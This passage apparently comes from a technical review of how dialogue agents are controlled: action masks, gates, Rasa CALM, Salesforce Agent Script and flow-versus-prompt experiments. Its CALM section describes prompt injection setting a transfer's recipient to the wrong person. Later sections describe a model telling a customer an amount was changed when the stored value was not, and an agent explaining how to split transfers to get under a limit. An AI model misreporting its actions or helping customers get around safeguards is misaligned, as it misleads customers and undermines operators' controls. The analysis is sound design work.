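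2. The program counts how often each fault occurred and how long each check took. In a small example with eight past customers, roaming was off for six, and asking about travel takes one turn. Airplane mode and the 2G setting each affected four, and checking them takes one turn and two turns.
3. A solver finds the cheapest sequence. Here it puts the checks in order of probability per turn, which is 0.75 for roaming, 0.5 for airplane mode and 0.25 for the 2G setting. For all eight customers this order takes 21 turns, and the other five possible orders take between 22 and 30.
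4. During a conversation, the controller sends the next check or account lookup itself. If a customer says something that the rules can't read, the model writes the reply. The controller also blocks the model from passing a customer to a person while useful checks remain, up to three times in a conversation.

The controller needed only 69 states to cover 1,721 training conversations, in which the agents wrote more than 18,000 different messages. The last 179 conversations added no new states. Older systems had enormous state spaces largely because they tracked every value a user might have said, while a troubleshooting controller needs to track only the facts that affect its next action.

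Vatsa and Eiers built three controllers, froze each one before drawing its test tasks at random, and corrected its most common faults in the next. The second controller, which used no language model, solved 90 of 114 tasks (79%). On the third controller's 114 test tasks, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 29% alone and 96% with the controller, which also cut its model calls by 93%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 110 tasks alone and 112 with the controller, and its calls per conversation fell from 16.9 to 0.25 and its cost from $0.49 to about one cent.

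A developer could also just write the solved policy into the prompt. Vatsa and Eiers tried this with Qwen on the second test set:

| How the agent ran | Tasks solved, of 114 | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Policy in the prompt as a checklist | 69 | 23.1 |
| Checklist with the exact wording of every message | 99 | 19.4 |
| Checklist, with step-by-step reasoning on | 103 | 19.5 |
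| Controller executes the policy | 102 | 4.9 |
| Controller executes the policy, with reasoning on for the model's turns | 112 | 0.76 |

Telling the model what to do produced most of the accuracy gain, especially when the model reasoned before each reply. Only executing actions directly removed the model calls. Training Qwen on Opus's successful conversations had a similar effect to telling it what to do. On the third test set, the trained model solved 100 tasks, compared with 109 with the controller, and still needed a model call at almost every turn.

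Optimising the order of the checks contributed little here. The second controller solved 102 tasks with the computed order, 103 with the order in the benchmark's own troubleshooting guide, and 97 with a random order. Qwen's failures usually came from handing the customer to a person before trying everything. The controller made every check, as a hand-written flow would have. The telecom result is therefore better evidence for executing a procedure in code than for learning one from data.

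Solving for the best policy did help in tasks where uncertainty is costly. In InventoryBench, a test of ordering stock under uncertain demand, the solved policy scored 0.625 without a language model, while the best published method scored 0.538. Belief states also helped a program decide what to do about failed software tests at Mozilla, where a failure may be a real fault or a random one and rerunning the test costs money. A controller that planned with the probabilities of each explanation cost $14.16 per failure, while one that treated the likelier explanation as certain cost $32.79. A simple rule, to rerun the test once and then ask a person, cost $13.23, but the difference between it and the planning controller was too small to separate from chance.

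Paek's objections apply only partly to this design. The developer still chooses what to minimise (in telecom, the number of customer turns), but a poor choice would do little harm when even a random order works. A person can read the policy as a list of 14 checks and move any one of them. Someone still has to design the state, though an AI coding agent did most of that work under the researchers' direction, writing 300 to 1,250 lines of code for each kind of task.

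The simulated customers remain a concern. In most of the telecom tests, Qwen played both the customer and the agent. When Opus played the customer on 64 tasks from the second test set, Qwen alone solved 45, or 70%, although it had solved only 27% of the full set with Qwen as the customer. The controller raised the total to 63, a gain of 28 percentage points instead of 62. Changing the simulator removed more than half of the measured benefit, mostly because the agent did better without the controller. No real customers took part, and they may describe their phones in ways that the reading rules miss or misread. The Pittsburgh test showed how far a system's success rate can fall when the public starts calling.

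The method also needs tasks that consist mainly of choosing among known actions. Vatsa and Eiers tried it on an agent that fixes bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, where most of the effort goes into writing new code. The controller could determine only 15 to 22% of the agent's turns, mostly repeats of a test the agent had already written. The combined system solved 19 of 63 attempts, against 14 for the agent alone, but the difference was not significant. The agent also solved 19 when a simple rule stopped it at its first passing test. When the controller only suggested stopping, the agent complied 6.5% of the time.

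## Combining rules with learned systems

A compromise between hand-written and learned policies appeared in 2008. Hand-written rules list the actions the system may take at each moment, and a learned component chooses among them. Several current designs for language model agents divide the work in much the same way.

### Rules that nominate actions

A POMDP policy can take any action at any time. Designers know that a system should not issue a ticket before asking where the caller is leaving from, but they cannot give the optimiser that rule directly. They could penalise the action in the rewards, but as Williams pointed out in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems* (2008), this complicates the state and only discourages an action that the company needs to rule out.

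Williams, then at AT&T, ran a hand-written dialogue manager and a POMDP side by side. An ordinary dialogue manager keeps a state *n*, such as the slots filled so far, and returns one action for it. Williams's version returned a set of allowed actions, *G*(*n*). The POMDP estimated the long-term reward *Q* of each action in that set, ignored all other actions, and took the best:

*a*\* = argmax *Q*(*x*, *a*), over the actions *a* in *G*(*n*).

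Here *x* is a short list of features from both components. After the caller's reply, the POMDP updated its belief state and the dialogue manager moved to its next state.

The test case was a telephone dialler for 50,000 AT&T employees. At the start of a call, the rules allowed the system only to ask for a name. Once the recogniser had returned a name, the system could ask again or confirm. It could ask for a city only if several employees shared the name, and for "office or mobile" only if the employee had both. It could transfer the call only after it had tried to confirm the name. This last rule did not require the caller to have said yes, so the learned policy still had to judge whether the evidence was good enough to transfer the call.

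Williams compared this hybrid with the lab's existing hand-written dialler and with a POMDP that could take any action at any time. Each learned policy trained on between 10 and 10,000 simulated calls and then handled 1,000 more. With enough training, both learned policies completed about the same share of calls, and both did better than the hand-written dialler. The hybrid's rules let it reach that level with far fewer training calls and permanently ruled out certain actions. Its results also varied less from one training run to the next.

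Williams trained and tested the policies on the same simulator, so the lead over the hand-written dialler may not hold with real callers. The guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator, because the rules apply whatever the policy has learned.

In another paper that year, Williams called the combination "the best of both worlds". It appealed to industry because designers already wrote programs that returned one action at each step, and could easily write ones that returned a few. Williams (2010) estimated in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* that a large commercial design had about 100 pages of flowcharts covering perhaps 1,000 situations, and that no single designer could keep ten times as many in mind. An optimiser could handle the finer distinctions within each situation.

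Even so, Putois and colleagues at Orange thought the method was unsuitable for commercial developers. Few developers had the skills to build and tune the POMDP. They also controlled the list of options but didn't learn why the system chose one over another, so they couldn't use that knowledge in other parts of the service.

### Action masks

Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017), in *Hybrid Code Networks*, applied the idea to a neural network. They replaced the belief state with a recurrent network, which reads a conversation one turn at a time and carries forward a summary in the form of a list of numbers. The network learns from example conversations what to include in the summary, so nobody has to design the state. The developer supplies ordinary code and a fixed list of action templates. A template can be a sentence with a gap for a city, or a call to an outside service such as a weather forecast.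 Each turn has five steps:

1. The program turns the user's sentence into numbers and picks out names, such as a city or a person.
2. The developer's code matches the names to database entries and stores them. It can also return an action mask, a list with a 1 for each action the system may take now and a 0 for each action it may not.
3. The network reads all of this, including the mask, and gives every action template a probability.
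4. The program multiplies each probability by its entry in the mask and rescales the results to add up to 1.
5. The program takes the most probable action, fills the gaps in its template, and either sends the sentence or makes the call.

If *p*ᵢ is the network's probability for action *i* and *m*ᵢ is the mask entry, the new probability is

*p*′ᵢ = *m*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σⱼ *m*ⱼ*p*ⱼ.

Suppose that in the flight booking the network assigns probabilities of 0.6 to booking, 0.3 to reading the flight back and 0.1 to asking for the date. The caller has not yet confirmed, so the mask entry for booking is 0. Multiplying by the mask gives 0, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0, 0.75 and 0.25, and the system reads the flight back.

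Rescaling also hides how much probability the network gave to actions the rules forbid. If the network had given 0.98 to booking, 0.015 to reading back and 0.005 to asking for the date, the result would still be 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Developers have to log the probabilities from before the mask to find rules that conflict with the training data, or cases where the network has badly misjudged the conversation.

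On a set of artificial restaurant conversations generated by rules, the hybrid got every turn right, compared with 96% for the best earlier learned system. On a second set, recorded from people talking to real restaurant systems, the best earlier system reproduced 51.1% of the recorded system's turns exactly, and the four versions of the hybrid reproduced between 52.7% and 55.6%. No version of the hybrid got more than 2% of these whole conversations right.

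On the real conversations, the two versions with a mask did slightly worse than the two without it, probably because the score measures how closely a system matches the recorded one, including its mistakes. The mask contained common-sense rules that the recorded system did not always follow, such as offering a restaurant only after the database has returned results. A mask can therefore lower the score while improving the behaviour. The clearer benefit was that the hybrid needed less training data. It matched earlier systems after training on 200 conversations instead of 1,618, though it also required about 250 lines of code.

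The researchers also compared the network with the rule-based system that Microsoft's customers were using for two support problems. The rules got the whole conversation right in 64.9% of test cases about forgotten passwords and 42.1% of those about blocked accounts. After training on about 30 labelled conversations, the network produced longer runs of correct actions than the rules did. This version of the network had no mask, because any question could reasonably follow any other. The comparison is therefore evidence for learning from examples but not for combining rules with learning.

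The old rules did help as a source of training data. The researchers used them to generate extra conversations in which the customer gives only expected answers. This improved the network a lot on blocked accounts, where the flow chart was large and only 56 real conversations were available.

The last experiment in *Hybrid Code Networks* returned to dialling by name, with a simulated caller. The mask prevented the system from placing a call before it had found a number. Removing the mask slowed training, as Williams had found in 2008.

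### Advice, gates and fixed paths

When the learned component is a language model, a developer can impose a rule at three strengths. Advice is a sentence in the model's instructions, such as "read the flight back before booking". A gate makes the booking tool unavailable until the caller says yes, but the model still decides how to ask, and it can answer a question about baggage first. On a fixed path, the program reads the flight back and makes the booking itself, which is how the Bellman controllers in the previous section handled most of their checks.

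Advice is the easiest to write, and a good model follows it nearly every time, but small failure rates add up over a long task. If a model complies with probability *p* at each of *n* independent steps, it completes the task without a violation with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% compliance and 20 steps, that is about 82%.

| Compliance at each step | Clean run over 5 steps | Over 20 steps | Over 50 steps |
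|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

For 99% of 20-step runs to have no violations, the model would have to comply 99.95% of the time at each step.

Violations in real conversations are probably not independent, since a confused or insistent caller may cause several in one call while most calls have none. If an agent complies 99% of the time at each of 20 steps, multiplying the rates gives 82% of calls with no violations. The actual share could be as low as 80%, if no two violations fall in the same call, or as high as 99%, if they all fall in the same 1% of calls. Because 82% is near the low end, a developer should measure whole conversations instead of multiplying rates for single steps.

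Violations also do more harm at some steps than at others. Suppose that 3 of the 20 steps can do lasting harm, such as moving money. Gating only those three raises the share of runs without a violation only from 82% to 84%, but the remaining violations are all in steps where a mistake does no lasting harm. The developer also avoids turning the whole conversation into a fixed path, which would need arrows for all the callers' detours.

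### CALM: the model writes commands

*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that gives the model less to decide. In CALM (Conversational AI with Language Models), a system from Rasa, which makes software for building chatbots, the model reads the conversation and translates the latest message into one or more commands that a conventional program carries out. There are only seven commands, which start a flow, cancel a flow, set a slot, ask the user to clarify, answer from a knowledge base, make small talk, or hand the conversation to a person.

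| Message | What the model's commands do |
|---|---|
| "I want to transfer $55 to John" | Start the transfer flow, set the recipient to John and the amount to 55 |
| "sadly", in reply to a question about flying economy | Set economy class to true |
| "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?" | Set the amount to 45 and start the balance flow |
| "card" | Ask which of three card services the user wants |

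The developer writes flows, but they are much shorter than telephone call flows. The simplest flow for a money transfer has three steps: collect the recipient, collect the amount and send the money. It doesn't include what the user might say. Rasa's *Designing the Logic Behind Conversations* explains that a flow lists the information to collect, the data to read and write, and the branches that depend on them, but not every path a conversation can take.

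Corrections, interruptions and cancellations have their own ready-made flows, which the developer can change. The program keeps active flows in a stack, with the newest on top. If the user asks for their balance during a transfer, the balance flow goes on top, and when it ends, the transfer resumes. The GOSUB arrow of 2001 worked the same way, except that a language model now recognises when a user wants to switch flows.

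A longer example flow for the transfer also checks the account balance. If there is too little money, the flow erases the amount and asks for it again, but keeps the recipient. Before sending the money, it asks for a final confirmation, and a setting makes it ask even if the slot for the answer is already full. Because the model can fill any slot at any time, without this setting a user who opened with "Send $50 to John, and yes, I'm sure" could confirm the transfer before the system had read anything back.

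The model can fill slots and add flows to the stack, but it can't directly edit or remove the flows already there. According to Bocklisch and colleagues, this prevents a malicious user from overriding the business logic through prompt injection, which means planting text that a model mistakes for instructions. The claim holds for the order of the steps, because the engine will still check the balance and ask for confirmation. But a successful injection could set the recipient to the wrong person, and the engine would then follow the correct steps with the wrong recipient.

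The same applies to ordinary misunderstandings, such as starting the flow for cancelling a card when the user only wanted to freeze it. The clarify command helps only if the model chooses it.

To test CALM, the researchers built a bank account assistant twice, once with CALM and GPT-4 and once with Rasa's older method, which assigned each message to one of a fixed list of intents. The CALM version passed 68 of 71 test conversations (95.8%) with 1,169 lines of code and data, and the older version passed 34 (47.9%) with 1,713. Rasa built both versions, using the test conversations as a guide. The tests varied what users did but not how they worded it. Bocklisch and colleagues warn against relying on the numbers too much and suggest a trial with real users. The comparison shows that a language model interprets users better than an intent classifier, but it does not show how much the flows contributed,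 because it did not include a freely acting agent.

CALM can handle more flows than fit in the model's prompt by first retrieving the 20 whose descriptions best match the message. In the researchers' tests, the right flow was always among those 20. If they tested this on their example assistant, which had only 14 flows, the right flow could not have been left out.

Rasa has since allowed the model more freedom. Rasa 3.14 introduced a test version of autonomous steps, in which a flow hands part of a conversation to an agent that chooses its own actions, and then the flow takes over again. In its autumn 2025 update, Rasa also let flows call outside tools directly. For a share purchase, the developer specifies which slots supply the stock and the quantity, so the model never writes those arguments.

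On 20 October 2026, Rasa released a test version of Mantle, a second way of building agents alongside CALM. A Mantle agent consists of skills. According to Rasa's *Changelog* for Mantle, each skill has instructions in ordinary prose, which can include ordered blocks of steps. The steps can collect values, and they still have the setting that makes the agent ask a question even when it already has the answer. Each skill has its own memory, and its tools can't write to another skill's memory or read another skill's private fields. Mantle therefore combines all three strengths of control, with prose as advice, memory limits as gates and ordered blocks as something close to a fixed path.

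### Agent Script: code around the model's turn

Salesforce, which sells customer management software, took a different approach in Agent Script, a language for writing agents on its Agentforce platform. An Agent Script file contains both code and instructions for the model. *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) presents two versions of the same weather service, one in plain instructions and one in Agent Script. The plain instructions tell the model to call the forecast tool with the user's city and country. The script takes the city and country from two stored variables but sets no source for the number of days or the choice of hourly detail, which are apparently left to the model. Much of the script is still advice, such as a line telling the model to highlight notable weather trends.

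Salesforce's Agent Script has been generally available since February 2026. According to the company's guide for software architects, an agent consists of subagents, each for one kind of request, and each subagent has three blocks. Code in the first block runs before the model receives anything, the middle block can mix code with instructions to the model, and code in the last block runs after the model has replied. Salesforce calls one pass through the blocks a parse. A new parse starts when the conversation enters the subagent, after every tool call, and whenever the user sends another message.

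The guide's main example is a bank transfer:

1. Code checks for a source account, a destination and an amount above zero. If one is missing, the model asks for it.
2. Code compares the amount with the transfer limit. If the amount is too high, the model offers the customer some alternatives.
3. Code fetches the balance and works out any shortfall.
4. A variable, `validation_passed`, starts as false and becomes true only when every check succeeds. Until then, the platform leaves the transfer tool out of the list that it sends to the model.
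5. When the model calls the tool, the platform takes both accounts and the amount from stored variables.

Suppose a customer with $300 asks to send $500. The third step finds a shortfall of $200, so the variable stays false. Code assembles a message with the balance, the requested amount and the shortfall, and the model delivers it. When the customer agrees to send $300, the checks run again and the transfer tool becomes available.

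The gate works much like an action mask, since the forbidden action cannot happen whatever the customer says. A gate that refuses a call after the model makes it can give a reason for the model to pass on, whereas a model without the tool may respond as if the bank doesn't offer transfers. The example deals with this by storing a second variable that records which check failed.

In the example, code saves time by fetching the balance only if it has not already done so. If the customer then switches to another source account, the stored balance still belongs to the first account unless the script clears it. VoiceXML forms had the same fault when a caller changed a city and the form kept the old state.

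According to Salesforce, the platform also calls a model to choose a subagent, although it can skip the call when the choice is obvious. If a request is sent to the wrong subagent, the customer goes through reliable checks for a task they did not ask for.

### Faults that the code introduces

Salesforce's guide describes several ways in which the code can fail. Most come from the order in which the blocks run and how often.

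A gate that stays open can cause a loop. In the guide's example, an action is available whenever the variable `interest` is not empty. After the action runs, the variable still has a value, the platform doesn't withdraw the action, and the model has no instruction to stop, so it can call the action again in every parse. In the bank transfer, the same mistake could send the money twice. The developer has to close the gate by resetting its variable after the action or by adding another variable to record that the action has run.

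A gate can also depend on the model without the developer noticing. If the model sets the variable that opens the gate, for example by recording that the customer has proved their identity, then the gate is only as reliable as the model's judgement. Salesforce tells developers to always have code set these variables. CALM's confirmation slot has a weaker version of this problem, because the model interprets the user's answer. Any condition that depends on what a person meant has to rely partly on the model, unless the system asks the person to press a key or button.

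Checks can fail to run at all. A developer can mark a tool's output for immediate display, and as soon as the model decides to show it, the platform stops parsing and skips the last block. If that block was supposed to run a compliance check or move to the next subagent, that step doesn't happen. Salesforce's remedy is to put such logic in the first block of the next subagent.

Code in the first block has the opposite problem, because it runs in every parse. If the model makes three tool calls while answering one message, the block runs four times. A counter there would count parses instead of messages, and code that sends a text would send four. A jump to another subagent there can create a loop.

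The old telephone platforms had similar traps, such as forms that reset their variables when a caller returned to them. These faults are easier to find than a model's lapses because the same sequence of events always triggers them, so a tester can write a test for each. But an agent that runs code around a model can have both kinds of fault.

### When the agent's words and its records differ

A Hybrid Code Network chose its sentences and tool calls from a single list of templates, so one mask could block either. A developer could forbid "Your ticket is booked" until the booking had succeeded. A language model writes its own sentences, so blocking its booking tool does not stop it from telling the customer that the ticket is booked.

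Systems that chose from fixed sentences could still make claims they had not checked. In one conversation reprinted in *Hybrid Code Networks*, a user asks for a restaurant that serves canapés, and the recorded system replies that there is none, although it has not searched the database during that conversation. The new network's developers built a table of searches that return nothing, so that the network's answer depended on stored data.

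With a language model, any value mentioned in conversation can differ from the stored one. Suppose a customer changes a transfer from $100 to $110, and the model replies, "Done, I've changed it to $110," but nothing updates the variable that holds the amount. The platform reads that variable and sends $100. Taking arguments from variables prevents the model from inventing them, but a promise in the model's reply then doesn't change what the platform does.

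CALM avoids most of this by default. According to Rasa, the assistant sends prewritten messages, so a confirmation contains the amount that the engine will send. An optional component has a model reword these messages to fit the conversation. In one example from Bocklisch and colleagues, it turns "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" into a sentence explaining that the assistant cannot add users to a card. They acknowledge that rewording may not preserve the exact meaning and let the developer decide whether that is acceptable, but they give no figures for how often the meaning changes. Rasa lets developers apply the component to selected messages only, so a cautious developer could allow rewording for apologies and small talk but not for amounts, dates, names or reports that something has been done.

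In phone calls, the transcript can also contain words the caller never heard. If a caller interrupts the agent halfway through a sentence, the transcript may still include the whole sentence, and the model may respond as if the caller knows about a fee mentioned at the end. Since October 2026, Rasa has given the model the last word the caller heard, but only with some speech synthesis services.

### What a gate cannot control

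A gate on actions doesn't prevent false statements. A model that can't make a transfer can still quote the wrong fee or promise a refund that the bank doesn't give. Developers can check the text of each reply before sending it. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from 2023, combines such checks with flows. A model gives each user message a short label, and the program follows the developer's flow for that label if there is one. Otherwise the model proposes the next step. Agentforce also checks whether a reply agrees with the data the agent has retrieved, but according to Salesforce, that check itself calls a model. Checks of this kind make false statements less likely, but they will miss some errors, so they don't offer the guarantee that a gate on an action does.

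A gate also can't prevent harm done through the actions it allows. It tests only conditions that someone has written down, using information the system has. In the bank example, a customer sending savings to a fraudster passes every check because the account is valid, the balance is sufficient and the customer confirms the transfer. Rasa's *Thinking CALMly* recommends hiding a flow from customers who should not have access to it. This helps when the danger depends on who is asking, but not when an authorised customer asks for something harmful.

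Several permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. When a transfer exceeds the limit, Salesforce's example agent offers the customer three options, including splitting it into several transfers. This is helpful if the limit exists only because the payment system can't process larger sums. But if the bank set the limit to cap the loss from a stolen account, the agent is explaining how to get around it, and each smaller transfer will pass the check. To enforce a limit of that kind, the developer would have to store the day's total and check that instead.

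## Experiments that compare flows with freely acting models

Rasa's test of CALM did not include a prompt-controlled agent. In 2025 and 2026, several groups compared such agents with ones that have a flow or controllers around the model. Their results conflict, partly because they used different models, but more because they defined a flow differently and used different criteria for a successful conversation.

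### FlowAgent and users who leave the script

*FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent meant to follow a procedure and still cope with users who don't. The developer writes the procedure in a notation called Procedure Description Language (PDL). The first part of a PDL file lists the tools the agent may call and the kinds of reply it may give, with the steps that must come before each. In the main example, a hospital booking, the agent must check the hospital before it checks the department, and the department before it looks for free appointments. The second part sets out the procedure in a mixture of Python-like code and plain English.

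The model has the whole file in its prompt and chooses each step itself. Before each decision, a controller adds advice to the prompt about which steps have unmet preconditions. After the decision, another controller checks the proposed step against the same preconditions. If the agent tries to look for appointments before checking the department, the code rejects the step and returns a reason, and the model tries again. Other controllers limit repeated tool calls and the length of the conversation. FlowAgent is therefore a prompt-controlled agent with action gates.

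The preconditions also apply to some replies. The agent may announce the result of a booking only after the booking tool has run, which would keep what it tells the user consistent with its records. But the published prompt tells the model to name its tool calls but not its replies, so it is unclear how the code would recognise an invented result in ordinary prose.

Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of off-script behaviour:

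- Intent switching: the user changes the request, for example to another hospital, or cancels it.
- Procedure jumping: the user skips a step or goes back to an earlier one.
- Irrelevant answering: the user avoids the agent's question by changing the subject or asking a rhetorical question.

The tests used 56 procedures, 50 from two public collections of task dialogues (SGD and STAR) and six from Tencent's own business. GPT-4o-mini played the users, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each user had reached their main goal. The rival agents had the same procedures in their prompts, as prose, code or a flowchart, but had no controllers. The table gives success rates with GPT-4o as the agent and shows only the best of the three rivals in each case.

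| Procedures | On script, best rival | On script, FlowAgent | Off script, best rival | Off script, FlowAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's own | 62.5% | 67.7% | 18.2% | 32.0% |
| STAR | 40.2% | 42.8% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| SGD | 34.6% | 32.8% | 4.0% | 7.2% |

FlowAgent's lead on Tencent's procedures grew from 5 points to 14 when users left the script. Shi and colleagues call FlowAgent's decline "slight", but its success rate fell by more than half on Tencent's procedures and by more than three quarters on the other two sets. With each of these agents, most users who left the script did not reach their goal.

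The team also removed the controllers one layer at a time. On Tencent's procedures, removing the checks after each decision lowered the success rate by less than 2 points, and removing the advice as well lowered it by another 12. STAR showed the same pattern, while on SGD the checks mattered more. These figures deserve some caution, because the complete system's success rate on Tencent's procedures is 57.3% in this test but 32.0% in the main one, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

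Shi and colleagues compared their system only with prompt-controlled ones. They did not test a conventional flow, in which a program picks the next node, so their results can't show whether such a flow loses its advantage when users stray from it.

### Vague operators and failing tools

*Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (Garcia, Cocola and Aceta, 2026) describes two versions of a spoken assistant for an industrial robot. The robot learns by watching an operator move objects by hand, and the assistant records when each demonstration starts and ends. The first version had all the rules in a single prompt. The second used a conventional flow, in which the model named the action the operator wanted, code checked whether the robot's current state allowed it, and a second model call wrote the reply.

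The experiment covered six models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning ("thinking"). Each configuration went through 166 turns in five scenarios, and a human reviewer marked whether it chose the right action. The flow helped most when the operator was vague, saying things like "picking ok", or tried to talk the assistant out of its rules. In that scenario, LLaMA 3.1 8B was right 51.1% of the time with the prompt (23 of 45 turns) and 88.9% with the flow (40 of 45).

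The flow raised every model's average score, but some models did worse with it in particular scenarios. With thinking on, Qwen3 14B fell from 93.8% to 81.2% when the operator was unsure what to do next, though that is a difference of only two turns out of 16 and may be chance. GPT-OSS 20B fell from 93.1% to 82.8% over repeated demonstrations, or from 54 to 48 of 58 turns, which is less likely to be chance. Garcia and colleagues gave each scenario equal weight, which gives GPT-OSS an overall gain of 5 points. If every turn counts equally, it gained three correct turns out of 166. The losses may occur because the first model call has to reduce whatever the operator says to one of six actions, including "no action", and the code can reject a wrong choice but can't correct it.

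An agent's tool calls can also depart from the plan. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, ran 703 simulated conversations about loans, online shopping and telecoms. The prompt-controlled agent received the whole procedure at once, while the flow-controlled agent received one node at a time, and code chose the next node from the tool's result, such as a risk rating. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, extra or out of order. Otherwise, its score was the share of tool-call arguments that were correct.

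| GPT-4o's score when | Whole procedure in the prompt | One node at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything worked | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool failed | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The user lacked required information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

The flow made a difference only when something went wrong. An agent should stop after a failed credit check, but the prompt-controlled agent often carried on without the result. The flow was good at stopping because its next node needed that result. Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which handles more than 6,000 calls a day with this kind of flow. Their simulated user also kept to the planned path, so the benchmark doesn't test digressions.

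An experiment outside dialogue tested what happens when the situation changes in a way the flow's author did not foresee. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), Alderete, Benthall and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work out which objects switch on a machine, and changed the rule partway through. One agent followed a fixed graph of four states: testing objects singly, testing combinations, weighing the evidence and verifying the answer. No state dealt with a change of rule. Another agent had a monitor that could add such a state when the evidence warranted it.

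The fixed graph still accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, while the monitor mainly kept the agent from settling too early on the old rule. A graph can evidently help in a situation it doesn't describe, at least when the model still chooses its own moves within the graph. Neither the graph nor the monitor helped reliably when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time.

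### Flows that did worse than a prompt

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest result against flows. The researchers wrote procedures for booking travel (14 nodes), fixing problems with Zoom (14 nodes) and processing insurance claims (55 nodes). Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran each procedure in two ways. In one, its prompt contained the whole flowchart. In the other, LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents as graphs, gave it the instructions for one node at a time, and an extra model call at each branching point chose which branch to follow. Each version held 200 simulated conversations per procedure, and a Claude model scored them from 1 to 5. A task success score of 3 or less counted as a failure.

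| Procedure | Failures, prompt | Failures, flow | Cost per conversation, prompt | Cost per conversation, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 11.5% | 24% | $0.103 | $0.077 |
| Zoom | 0.5% | 9% | $0.076 | $0.054 |
| Insurance | 5% | 17% | $0.223 | $0.174 |

The travel flow sometimes jumped to the end before the user had what they wanted, or looped between gathering details and assessing them. In the insurance flow, one wrong step at the start led to the wrong questions and then the wrong coverage decision.

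In this flow, though, the model rather than code picked the arrow at every branching point, without seeing the rest of the procedure. The flow therefore added places to go wrong, much like a call router that sends callers down the nearest branch, and offered no guarantee in return. Balaji and colleagues had code pick the arrow from a tool's output, and with GPT-4o their flow did at least as well as the prompt. The procedures that Dennis and colleagues tested also used no tools, so a gate had no action to block, and nobody could check a booking that the agent announced. They accept that flows may still help with tools or with weaker models.

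Even a reliable flow can hurt performance by hiding later steps from the model. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) compared two versions of an agent on SOP-Bench, a set of business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods, that involve no conversation with a customer. One version had the full procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server released one step and waited for the model to report on it before releasing the next. Across four models, the second version scored 22 points lower than the first on classifying videos and 14 points lower on one test of referral fraud. Both procedures branch heavily, and an agent that can't look ahead may take a branch that a later step would have ruled out.

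At two steps, the customer service procedure checked whether to escalate a complaint before checking whether to resolve it, so the agent escalated complaints it could have resolved. Designers of telephone dialogue systems would have recognised this fault. In pilot runs, the step-by-step version scored 14 points below the prompt. Putting the resolution check first cut the gap to 4 points. The records of each step made the fault easy to find, but Schabert and Peters found it on the same tasks they later used for the evaluation, so the corrected procedure may fit those tasks unusually well.

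### Whether stronger models need flows less

The four models in that experiment differ widely in ability, and all can run on a company's own computers. The table lists them from weakest to strongest. A run counted as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the tools the task required.

| Model | Followed the procedure, prompt | Followed the procedure, one step at a time | Correct and followed the procedure, prompt | Correct and followed the procedure, one step at a time | Change in all correct answers |
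|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Only the smallest model became clearly more accurate, and only among answers backed by the procedure. The other three gave slightly fewer correct answers in total. A clearer procedure helped them more. Schabert and Peters rewrote the original texts with exact tool names, decision thresholds and words such as "MUST", and this alone raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 83%. Releasing the rewritten procedure one step at a time then lowered it to 78%.

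In the robot experiment, the flow helped LLaMA 3.1 8B most, raising its correct actions from 101 to 154 out of 166. This model understood the operator but lost track of the procedure. LLaMA 3.2 3B improved only from 83 to 93, probably because a flow is of little use to a model that can't tell what the operator wants. Two of the larger models had little to gain because they started high, with Qwen3 14B with thinking going from 149 to 152 and GPT-OSS 20B from 143 to 146.

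Models from the leading companies partly fit this pattern. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested several on τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark that Vatsa and Eiers also used. In its system, a second model reads the conversation after each customer message, finds the agent's place in a graph of the company's policy, and gives the agent the first step it has not yet completed. Code stores that place and blocks the first unauthorised attempt to change an account, but an immediate second attempt can succeed. The score is the share of tasks an agent solves on all four attempts. On airline tasks, the system raised GPT 5.4's score from 46% to 62% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48% to 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored highest of the three without the system, improved only from 72% to 78%.

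Telecom tasks were much harder for GPT 5.4, and the guide raised its score on them from 19% to 61%. More than half of the rules in the telecom policy require steps in a particular order, compared with less than 5% in the airline and retail policies. Kang and colleagues also ran FlowAgent's controllers on a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks. GPT 5.4 reliably solved 10 tasks alone, 14 with FlowAgent and 27 with the guide. It solved 13 when they removed the guide and put the graph in its prompt instead. On 40 retail tasks, the same change lowered the number from 23 with the guide to 14. Dennis and colleagues found the opposite when they put a flowchart in a prompt.

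Stronger models may be closing even the telecom gap. In Vatsa and Eiers's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved nearly every telecom task without a controller, although they scored single attempts and used a different set of tasks. A flow's effect on task completion therefore depends on how hard the task is for the model, and shrinks as the model approaches a perfect score.

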